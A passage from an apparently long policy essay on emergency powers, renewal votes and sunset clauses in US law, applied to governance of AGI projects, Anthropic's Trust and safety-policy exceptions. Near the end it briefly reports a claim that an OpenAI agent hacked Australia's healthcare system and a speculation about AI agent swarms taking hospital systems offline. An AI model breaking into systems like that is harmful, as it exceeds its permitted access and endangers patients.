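In 1973 a Senate committee found four old national emergencies still in force, according to the history journalist Little. One was Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four and set rules for new ones. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that presidents must declare an emergency publicly and that it lapses after a year by default. But the president can renew it by publishing a notice and sending it to Congress in the 90 days before the anniversary.

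No law defines an emergency, and declaring one can unlock about 150 legal powers, according to a Brennan Center count cited in WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*. Some of these powers apply to AI companies.

The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house and doesn't go to the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), immigration officials had suspended a foreign student's deportation, and the House of Representatives had cancelled the suspension by a vote of its own. The Supreme Court held that Congress could not overrule the executive this way. It had to pass a measure through both houses and present it to the president. The concurrent resolution also bypassed the president, so in 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

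A president will usually veto an attempt to end his emergency. Overriding him takes two thirds of each house, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators, even if everyone else in Congress wants to end it. Since *Chadha*, American law has required opponents to win a supermajority to end an emergency, whereas Ackerman's rule requires the holder of the power to win one to continue it.

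In 2019 both houses of Congress voted to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution. The emergency stayed in force because Congress lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override him, according to *Спецрежимный президент* (2026), an account of his emergencies in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The Senate had voted 59 to 41 to end the emergency, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of two-thirds. If the emergency had needed 60 per cent of the Senate to continue, its opponents would have needed only 41 votes to end it, 18 fewer than they had.

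Congress has ended an emergency when the president did not object. In April 2023 Joe Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency, but he had already planned to let it end a month later.

The Act also requires each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on whether to end each emergency. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* notes that earlier reports found no evidence that Congress had done this properly. Skipping the review has no consequence. In 1987 a federal appeals court rejected the argument that an emergency over Nicaragua had ended because Congress had not considered a vote on it. If emergencies lapsed whenever Congress failed to meet, the president's allies would have a reason to hold the meeting.

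### Nearly fifty emergencies at once

The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Its notes show that 47 were clearly still in force, while The Preamble counts 48. On 26 August Trump declared another, to protect the electricity grid (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency*, 2026).

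The oldest of the 47 emergencies dates from 14 November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis in Tehran. Five more began in the 1990s. George W. Bush declared another three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and presidents have renewed it 25 years in a row. Truthout reports that Trump justified the renewal in his latest notice by saying that "the terrorist threat continues". Julie Myers Wood, who worked on the related sanctions at the Treasury, explained why nobody stopped renewing it: "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic."

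Diamond (2026) points out in *One Emergency After Another* that in January 2026 Trump extended his energy emergency for a year without further explanation. Diamond, a lawyer who studies the administration's energy policy, thinks the declaration is a way to get around environmental law. Federal agencies have used it to keep coal plants open, but the government has also tried to block wind farms, which makes little sense if the country is short of energy.

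An emergency declaration can also outlast the measures it supports. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets presidents restrict foreign trade and finance after declaring an emergency. The declarations stayed in force, according to the trade guide *Understanding the New Section 122 Tariffs* (2026), and a month later Trump renewed the one about the trade deficit.

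The total makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Most of these declarations support sanctions, such as those on North Korea or on people who have fuelled the war in Sudan, and Congress would probably approve many of them if it had to vote. Because it never has to, nobody can tell which ones it would approve.

Even missing the renewal deadline may not end an emergency. The Brennan Center notes that a second Iran emergency, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the president published the renewal notice late. It is still in force. A president also loses nothing by letting an emergency expire if he can declare a new one on his own signature. The electricity emergency of August 2026 followed one that Trump declared on the same subject in May 2020, which no president seems to have either continued or formally ended.

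### Why nobody has fixed it

In 2004, Ackerman called the Act a first step and said experience had shown the need for "radical revision". The best-known attempt is the ARTICLE ONE Act, which Republican senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019. It would have ended each emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Diamond writes that reform efforts after Trump's first term failed, and he expects Trump to veto any bill that reduces his powers.

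The idea returned after the elections of November 2026, which gave the Democrats control of the next Congress. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) urges Congress to use the opportunity. According to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026), he and another legal scholar, Joshua Braver, want short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer review by judges. These are the right changes, but the Democrats are far short of the two thirds needed to override a veto, so they would need the agreement of the president, whose power they want to limit.

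An AGI project's founders could avoid this trap by requiring a vote for every renewal from the start and ensuring that the holder cannot veto a change to the rule. Congress had accepted presidential emergencies in 1976 on the understanding that it could end them by simple majority, but the Court's reasoning in *Chadha* removed that check and left the powers in place. A charter can guard against this by providing that the emergency authority ends if a court or a later amendment removes the vote on renewal.

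Some of Trump's supporters treat the two-thirds requirement as an advantage. In August 2026 a talk-show host urged him to declare an emergency over elections and so impose voting rules the Senate had not passed. The host told him that only two thirds of both houses could overturn the declaration. Trump did not commit, but replied, "Stranger things have happened", according to The Blaze's *Trump has media and left panicking over election national emergency threat* (2026).

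### Surveillance powers that only Congress can renew

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set several of its new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005 unless a new law extended them. Congress extended them repeatedly, sometimes for only a few months, and the National Security Agency (NSA) secretly used one of the powers to collect records of almost all Americans' phone calls. In 2015, Congress let the powers lapse for about two days and then passed a law that ended the bulk collection.

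The 2015 deadline differed from the earlier ones because Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked documents about the programme two years before. The earlier deadlines had made Congress vote, but most members and the public did not know what was being renewed. That supports Ackerman's view that a renewal vote needs an opposition with access to the documents.

Three of the surveillance powers expired in March 2020. They let investigators demand business records, follow a suspect from phone to phone under one warrant, and monitor a foreign suspect with no known ties to a terrorist group. That May the Senate voted 80 to 16 to renew them with changes, but Trump threatened a veto and the House never passed the Senate's version. Investigators could still use the powers in cases that had begun before the deadline.

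Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is more important to the intelligence agencies. It lets them collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. That includes foreigners' communications with Americans, and the FBI can search the collected data for those Americans. Congress added the section in 2008 and has to renew it every few years. In 2024 the Senate voted 60 to 34 to renew it, minutes before it was due to expire, according to California Insider's *Congress Grapples With Spy Law Renewal as Deadline Looms*.

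The next deadline was 20 April 2026. Trump wanted 18 more months with no changes. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026) reports that this proposal and a five-year renewal failed in the House. The table gives the votes that followed, as reported by ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026), The Washington Times (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

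| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Extend for 10 days | Passed |
| 29 April | Renew for three years, with new limits on FBI searches | Passed the House 235–191, but the Senate did not take it up |
| 30 April | Extend for 45 days, to 12 June | Passed the Senate by voice vote and the House 261–111 |
| 11 June | Another short extension | Failed in the House 198–218 |

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June. Democrats had refused to support another extension while Bill Pulte, the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, was acting director of national intelligence.

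The agencies did not have to stop, because in March a special court that meets in secret had approved another year of collection. The government can rely on that approval until March 2027. The approval made it safer for members to vote against renewal, because doing so would not immediately shut down a major source of intelligence. But it also allows the surveillance to continue for nine months after the law behind it expired.

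### Do expiry dates bring real review?

Gersen argues that temporary laws suit newly recognised risks because legislators can learn between votes. He worries about strings of short renewals, but these can end, as one did in 2026, when the House approved two short extensions and refused the third. El Salvador's Assembly has never refused an extension. The American Congress was divided, and no party leader controlled enough votes. In the Senate, opponents can also delay most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate, a threshold close to the second step of Ackerman's timetable.

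The deadlines produced some reform. In 2024 Congress required FBI staff to get a supervisor's approval for searches for Americans and to record the reasons in writing. The House's three-year bill of April 2026 would have added tougher criminal penalties for abuse. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the programme, allowed the first short extension because House Republicans who wanted changes had asked for time to bargain. He said the extension "makes reform more likely and expiration makes reform less likely", according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Congress punts on surveillance powers after failing to authorize a long-term extension* (2026). The deadline gave critics influence only while supporters feared that the programme would expire.

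But the people who want the power renewed are again withholding evidence that Congress needs to judge it. The secret court's March ruling reportedly found that analysts had used search filters to reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records that the 2024 law required. By law the government had to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September. Two senators complained in late October that it had published neither, and *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026) reported in mid-November that the ruling was still secret.

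The timing of a vote can matter as much as the threshold. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wants the outgoing Congress to renew Section 702 in December, as part of the annual defence bill. He told reporters that a renewal by the new Democratic Congress would be "very different". Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that Trump's attorney general and intelligence chiefs also want to act before January, because the new Congress would probably demand warrants for searches about Americans. Similarly, the chief executive of an AGI project could ask a friendly board to renew emergency authority for a year just before new directors join. A charter could prevent this by ending every renewal soon after the board's membership changes.

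### Tariffs: 150 days and no more

Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets a president tax imports by up to 15 per cent to deal with serious problems in the country's international payments. The tax can last at most 150 days unless Congress extends it. Trump used the section on 20 February 2026, hours after the Supreme Court ruled against his IEEPA tariffs. He imposed a 10 per cent tariff on most imports from every country, to run from 24 February until 12:01 a.m. on 24 July, according to White & Case's *Trump Administration Imposes 10% Section 122 Tariff* (2026).

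Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About the New Section 122 Tariffs* (2026) called the Section 122 tariff a "bridge tariff" that would last while officials prepared something more durable, and said Congress was highly unlikely to extend it. Congress did not extend it. A trade court ruled against the tariff, but the government appealed, and the appeal was still pending at the end of August, according to Strix's *The Section 122 Surcharge Ended July 24, 2026* (2026). The tariff therefore ended before the courts had finished reviewing it, as South Africa's tobacco ban had.

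The tariff expired on time. At the same minute, new tariffs of 10 or 12.5 per cent on 60 economies took effect under Section 301 of the same Act, according to Tradlinx's *Section 301 Replaced the Global Tariff* (2026). Section 301 allows tariffs against unfair trade practices. Z2Data's *How the Termination of Section 122 Tariffs Impacts Your Supply Chain* (2026) reports that officials had spent months preparing findings that dozens of countries did too little to keep goods made with forced labour out of their supply chains. The new tariffs end after four years only if no American industry that benefits from them asks to keep them, so Tradlinx is nearly right that they have no automatic expiry date.

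Most importers therefore saw little difference. S&P Global's *US trade policy is shifting from temporary tariffs to enduring leverage* (2026) notes that the president can also add or change tariffs under other sections without new legislation. This closely resembles South Africa's use of its disaster law, except that the American government started with the strictly limited power and moved to a looser one when its time ran out.

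The limit still achieved something. Section 122 needed only a proclamation, but Section 301 required officials to investigate and publish reasons that a court can examine. Countries outside the 60 escaped the replacement tariffs. Trump also did not try to proclaim a second 150 days, though the law doesn't clearly forbid it. A hard limit can push a government from a power with few conditions to one with more, which is useful even if the policy continues.

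The same could happen in an AGI project. Suppose its chief executive may suspend outside safety tests for 150 days. On the last day he could reclassify the model as an "internal prototype" to which the tests never applied. The limit's effect would depend on how hard it was to reclassify a model.

### Whether the holder can renew alone

The three rules have very different terms, but term length does not explain the results. A national emergency expires after a year unless renewed, a shorter term than Section 702's, yet dozens have lasted more than a decade.

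| | National emergency | Section 702 | Section 122 tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | 1 year | Set by Congress, most recently about 2 years | 150 days |
| Who can renew | The president | Congress | Congress |
| Votes that can end it, if everyone votes | 67 senators and 290 representatives | 41 senators or 218 representatives | 41 senators or 218 representatives |
| What happened in 2026 | Trump renewed dozens | Lapsed on 12 June | Expired on 24 July |

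The difference between these powers is who can renew them. Where the president can renew a power alone, he only has to file the paperwork before it expires. Where he needs Congress, the power can end against his wishes, as happened twice in 2026. Three cases are not many, and the powers differ in other ways. Sanctions on hostile governments are popular, while tariffs and surveillance of Americans divide both parties. But the 2019 border emergency was as divisive as tariffs or surveillance, and it survived even though majorities of both houses voted against it.

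The rule about who renews determines whether the legal power ends, but the activity can continue anyway. The surveillance continued under a court approval that had nine months left, and the tariffs continued under another section. An AGI project whose board votes on every renewal would need to prevent both. If the holder could use the last day of the emergency to approve a nine-month training run without safety tests, the board's refusal to renew would come too late to affect it. Every permission granted under emergency authority should therefore end when the authority does, with only as much extra time as engineers need to stop safely.

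## Emergency powers over AI in American law and proposals

A president could take charge of an AGI project without a new law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets him direct private companies in the name of national defence. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) still lets him cut a company off from foreign money and customers, although the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs imposed under it. Governors have emergency powers under state disaster laws. Legislators wrote these laws for wars, sanctions and floods, and only some require whoever holds the powers to seek someone else's approval to extend them.

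### Commanding, halting or favouring a company

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War, and three of its titles are still in force. Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and give them priority over other work. Title III lets the president offer loans, purchases and other financial help to expand production. Title VII lets the president gather information from companies and approve voluntary agreements between them.

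The president has wide discretion to use Title I and does not have to declare an emergency first. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he may use it when he "deems" it necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. At least before rationing a material across the civilian market, he must also find that the material is scarce and essential, and that meeting defence needs any other way would seriously disrupt civilian supply.

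The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, described in a memo how a government could use these powers on AI developers. Officials could command a project by giving government work priority on its cloud computers. They could halt one by allocating scarce chips only to companies that meet licensing conditions, or by ordering a company that fails them to do other work first. They could favour one by subsidising the hardware it needs. Title VII offers a gentler way to slow development, by giving companies that agree on a common pace with the president's approval a defence against antitrust suits. The institute considered the aggressive uses unlikely, partly because no president had allocated materials under Title I since the Cold War.

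Joe Biden's 2023 executive order used the Act to require AI companies to report on the training of their most powerful models, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. The order set no end date for the reports, which was unusual because earlier surveys under the same power had collected data from an industry only once. Trump revoked the order at the start of his second term, so an election ended this use of the Act, much as one ended Hungary's state of danger.

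### An expiry date for the Act but not for its orders

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years. The 1953 renewal shows how a sunset clause can remove powers. Congress kept three titles and let four expire, including the one that allowed the government to requisition property, so a president cannot use this Act to seize a laboratory outright.

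Recent renewals look more like the strings of short extensions that worry Gersen. The Defense Production Act lapsed in October 2025. In November, Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025), and in December extended it to 30 September 2026. A stopgap spending law then extended it to 11 December 2026. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the one-sentence extension appears between items on a food aid programme and fees for regulating toxic chemicals.

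GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed the stopgap funding bill by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48. Those margins are weak evidence of support for the Defense Production Act, because a member who opposed renewing it would have had to vote against funding the government. An AGI project could similarly put a renewal of emergency authority in the resolution that approves its annual budget, so its charter should require a separate vote on renewal.

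Some of the Act's effects also survive a lapse. During the 2025 gap, the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not issue new priority contracts or give priority to existing contracts that lacked it. But priority contracts already in place continued, and agencies could arguably place new orders under those that did not fix a quantity. A few sections of the Act, including the one on voluntary agreements, never expire.

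### The threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January Hegseth had directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Copp and Duncan report in *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff* that he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a Tuesday, and that the company had until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. A defence official said that Hegseth would otherwise invoke the Act to compel Anthropic to work with the Pentagon. The Pentagon maintained that it had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

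The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026), argues that the legality of such an order depends on what the government demands. If it wants the existing Claude without the contract's restrictions, he thinks lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the order is legal. If it wants Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the limits built into the model, he considers that more extreme. He calls the move from Biden's reporting rule to Title I an enormous escalation. Joel Dodge, an industrial-policy lawyer quoted in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), said that no government had ever used the Act to make a company produce something the company deemed unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service.

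Amodei refused on the Thursday, and the deadline passed without the government invoking the Act. Trump instead ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, according to Republic World's *Why Trump-Anthropic Row Puts US' Defense Production Act In Spotlight?* (2026). His written statement, "We don't need it, we don't want it", would have made it awkward to argue in court that Claude was essential to national defence.

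If Hegseth had gone ahead, a retrained Claude, and perhaps the contract itself, could have outlasted the Act's expiry date, which was then seven months away. Trump's actual response had no expiry date either, because the government doesn't need emergency powers to stop buying a product. Limits on emergency powers don't prevent this kind of pressure, which would strongly affect an AGI project that depends on government contracts.

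### Two proposals to limit the Act

In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for H.R. 7688, which would let the president use the Defense Production Act's Title I priority powers only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This limit is fairly weak because the president can declare and renew a national emergency on his own, though he would at least have to name the emergency in public. The bill would also extend the Act to September 2031, so Congress would vote on it less often, and would loosen Title III by dropping the rule that its larger purchases and subsidies need an act of Congress.

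A June 2026 amendment drafted for the annual defence bill, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would let the president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for at most a year, plus up to 180 days if he personally reported to Congress that the extension was essential. Any rationing of AI chips under Title I would therefore have to stop after about eighteen months. This would be a hard end like Poland's, but only if the president could not start a new year with a new finding.

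### Emergencies that come from abroad

IEEPA has a stricter trigger than the Defense Production Act but is easier to extend. The president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the country. He can then block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. The emergency lasts a year, and he alone decides whether to renew it.

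The president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to forbid American cloud companies to serve a foreign laboratory, or to keep a foreign fund from investing in an American one. In August 2023 President Biden used it to restrict American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, chips and quantum computing. IEEPA would be poorly suited to making an American company with American owners start or stop a training run. In an AI race, its main use would be to hold back foreign rivals, and presidents could renew such an emergency every year, as they do dozens of others.

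### What a governor could do

State disaster laws are less well known but could be used faster on a particular data centre. Kevin Frazier, writing in October 2026 for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that many define a disaster broadly enough to cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. A governor who declares a disaster can often suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. A governor could therefore close a laboratory after an accident, or help one by suspending the state's AI safety rules.

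The time limits vary by state. A 1945 Michigan law let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, but the state's Supreme Court struck down the law during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, sets no fixed time limit. The governor must end an emergency as soon as conditions allow, and the legislature can end it by resolution, but it otherwise continues without a vote. California's Covid-19 emergency lasted almost three years.

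| | Defense Production Act, Title I | IEEPA | Pennsylvania | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | President | President | Governor | Governor |
| Trigger | President judges it necessary for national defence | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | Actual or imminent disaster | Disaster or extreme peril, including cyberterrorism |
| Duration | Until the Act expires | 1 year | 21 days | No fixed end |
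| Who renews | Congress, for the whole Act | President | Legislature | No renewal needed |

### Frazier's four reforms

Frazier wrote after a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area where employees of leading AI companies warned about their own models. One speculated that swarms of AI agents could take hospital systems offline. Frazier accepts that a governor might one day need emergency powers against such a threat. He worries that fear will lead officials to use those powers too early, and that legislatures will limit them only after someone has abused them, as several did after the pandemic.

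Frazier's first reform is an objective trigger. A governor would need verifiable findings to declare an emergency, and public anxiety or a company's unexamined internal warning would not be enough. Frazier suggests that the findings could come from a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved, and that the law could list particular kinds of incident, such as an AI system disrupting the power grid. He takes the idea from a model public health law that tells governors to consult the health authority before they declare an emergency.

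The second reform would make a declaration lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short window, such as 14 days. This would matter most in a state like Texas, where a governor can now act alone for a long time because the legislature meets for only a few months every other year and cannot call itself back. Under Frazier's rule, the governor would have to call the legislature into session to keep the power.

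The third reform sets a fixed term and requires a new vote and new evidence for each renewal. The fourth limits a governor in an AI emergency to a closed list of powers, which would leave out the most sweeping ones, such as commandeering property and suspending unrelated laws. Frazier answers the objection that emergencies need speed by pointing out that none of the reforms stops a governor from acting in the first hours.

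The independent technical body is the best part of the proposal, because it does the job Ackerman gave to opposition-led committees. A governor may be a poor judge of a company's evidence if the state depends on that company for jobs and tax revenue. Frazier doesn't say who would appoint the body or how it would get access to the company's records, and without access it could only repeat what the company told it. His trigger could also be slow. An internal warning may be the only evidence before the damage happens, so the body would need to check such warnings within hours.

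Frazier's scheme has no rising threshold, so a legislature could renew the emergency by simple majority as often as it liked, provided it had new evidence each time. If the governor's party held three quarters of the seats, it could renew indefinitely on its own votes, whereas Ackerman's timetable would stop it after about six months. Frazier relies on the evidence requirement to prevent this. El Salvador's constitution also ties each extension to the original danger, but its Assembly has kept renewing. Frazier's rule would be much stronger if the independent body had to confirm the danger before every renewal, not only at the start.

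### Sanders calls AI a national emergency

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency" and demanded that Congress act immediately. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he cited recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and the Australian prime minister's statement that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the country's healthcare system. He said that 81 per cent of Americans thought Congress was doing too little to regulate AI, and that he "would rather be safe than sorry".

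Sanders's speech had no legal effect, because only the president can declare a national emergency (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders was not asking for emergency powers, either. He wants legislation that pauses advanced AI and bans superintelligence (Giella 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*), and Congress can pass that as an ordinary law. He will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January, though the president could veto the bill.

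A real declaration could work against him, because it would give the new powers to Trump, whose Super Intelligence Force is meant to keep America ahead. A president with that aim could use an AI emergency to speed up data centre construction.

The Cato Institute agreed that Sanders had not invoked any legal power, but objected to his language. It compared him to the boy who cried wolf, because people may ignore later warnings of a real emergency, such as a widespread cyberattack. It also argued that requiring government approval for new technology would prevent the best outcomes along with the worst, and cited earlier alarms over the Y2K computer bug and GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that now looks harmless.

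The argument about crying wolf is plausible but unproven, and with nearly fifty national emergencies in force, one senator's speech can hardly weaken the word "emergency" much further. Cato's comparison with GPT-2 is weaker, because the fears about that model concerned what people might do with its text, while Sanders was citing damage that he said AI systems had already done. Cato makes a stronger point when it says that legislators should settle the limits on emergency powers before anyone declares an AI emergency.

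A sunset clause on a president's emergency powers restores the ordinary limits when the powers expire. If Congress did pass a pause on AI development, a sunset clause would instead let development resume. If renewing the pause also required a rising majority, a small minority could eventually end it by blocking renewal. A permanent law that a later majority could repeal would suit a pause better.

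## Anthropic and OpenAI: exceptions, pauses and rising thresholds

A company can set aside its own safety rules without a statute, because it wrote them and can change them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published policies on when they would hold back a dangerous model, and both have kept the option of loosening those policies if a rival doesn't hold back. Anthropic also has a rising voting threshold, but it serves a different purpose from Ackerman's.

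### A threshold that guards an overseer

In 2023 Anthropic announced a Trust of five people with no financial stake in the company, who would elect a growing share of its directors and a majority within four years. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the designers wanted a Trust that nobody could easily get round when the stakes were high, but also regarded it as an experiment that might need correcting. They therefore let stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agreed. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience and less need to adjust, and more would be at stake.

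According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees could also amend the Trust arrangement by agreement with the stockholders or, until the Trust could elect a majority of the board, with the directors. The supermajority was a "failsafe" for stockholders in case the trustees used their powers badly.

Ackerman's threshold rises for a similar reason, but his rule requires the holder of emergency authority to win the votes to keep it, whereas Anthropic's requires the people who want to remove a check to win them. At a threshold of 80 per cent, 21 voters in 100 could end an emergency under Ackerman's rule and save the Trust under Anthropic's.

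It matters a great deal whether a threshold makes emergency powers hard to extend or hard to end. The veto makes American presidents' emergencies hard to end, because Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override it. That protection would suit an independent overseer, but it is a very bad fit for the person who needs overseeing.

The two rules could work well together, because Ackerman's rule depends on the body that votes on renewal, and a threshold like Anthropic's would make that body harder to abolish. But a Trust that had stopped doing its job would be just as hard to remove as a good one.

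### Who can override the Trust now

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Trust had held the right to elect four of the seven directors since February. If the 2023 design still applied, the threshold for overriding the Trust should have finished rising by then.

Outsiders have found it hard to learn what that threshold is. Anthropic's 2023 account gave no percentages. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust. In October, in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong contributor loops (2026) reported finding no provision in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the Trust, but presumed that the trust agreement, which was not public, contained one. While the threshold is secret, an employee or a judge can't check whether 75 per cent of the votes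 was enough.

The share offering also changed who holds the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single new Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Employees other than the founders receive a separate class that votes only on limited matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

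Suppose an override needed 80 per cent of the general vote. The founders, with 50.1 per cent, would need about 60 per cent of the remaining votes to pass one. Everyone else would have at most 49.9 per cent, so no override could pass without the founders at any threshold above one half. The founders could therefore protect the Trust from investors who wanted more profit and less caution, but the Trust would have less protection from the founders, who include the chief executive and the president.

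Anthropic's defence, in a filing quoted by The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), is that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true of the present founders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also can't cast the Class F share alone. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each remaining founder has one vote on how to use it, and that if the founders cannot agree, the share is voted in proportion to everyone else's votes. But the people who run a project in an emergency should not be able to override its overseer, however good their intentions, and employees whose pay and prospects depend on management are not a very independent second vote.

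The founders' share has no expiry date. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares successive drafts of the filing and notes that the first had no such share and that the later version has "No time-based sunset". The Standard reports that the share disappears once most of the co-founders are gone. That could take decades, and an AGI project's most dangerous period might fall entirely within that time.

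OpenAI instead protects its overseer, the non-profit foundation that controls the company, through agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, which settled this structure in October 2025. OpenAI has to persuade these officials before it can change the terms, which is a better safeguard than a vote of insiders as long as the officials resist. A critic quoted by Fortune said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement to help it sell shares.

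### Could Anthropic's board end an emergency?

The Trust makes Anthropic's board more independent than most. Suppose the board had to renew an emergency under Ackerman's thresholds, and all three directors elected by the general shareholder vote, which the founders control, voted yes.

| Share needed | Votes needed, 7 directors | Trust-elected directors needed |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 4 | 1 of 4 |
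| 60% | 5 | 2 of 4 |
| 70% | 5 | 2 of 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 3 of 4 |

By the last step, two of the Trust's directors could end the emergency. But the 60 and 70 per cent steps both require five votes, so the second increase has no effect. On a small board, each step should require at least one more vote than the last.

Vacant seats could undermine the arrangement more easily than a change to the charter. One of the Trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and by early October the Trust had not replaced him. That left three directors from the Trust and three from the shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie, as loops points out. A simple-majority vote to renew his own emergency authority could have passed without the support of any Trust-elected director, unless the conflict of interest barred him from breaking the tie. A renewal rule should therefore count empty seats as votes against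 renewal.

The trustees are less exposed to management than the directors, though not completely separate from it. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, according to Zinner. They must give advance notice of appointments to the board's nominating committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. The Trust also works slowly because it can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and has to act by electing and removing directors.

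Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This matters because, in an emergency, the directors its trustees appoint would have to judge claims about a rival's progress or a model's behaviour. Independence makes it easier for them to say no, but they also need enough expertise, or good enough advisers, to judge when to do so.

### Exceptions for a race

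Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set safety standards that rose with a model's capabilities. The newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outrun its safeguards. A critic cited in the essay recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". The image comes from Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up and ignore his orders so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. Anthropic, however, could release itself from its commitment.

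Anthropic's 2023 policy already allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. The 2024 version set a much lower bar. Anthropic might reduce its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

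In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy again, as version 3, and dropped the pledge to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Over three years, the ground for an exception had changed from an imminent catastrophe to close competition, which is normal in the industry.

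OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

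| | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
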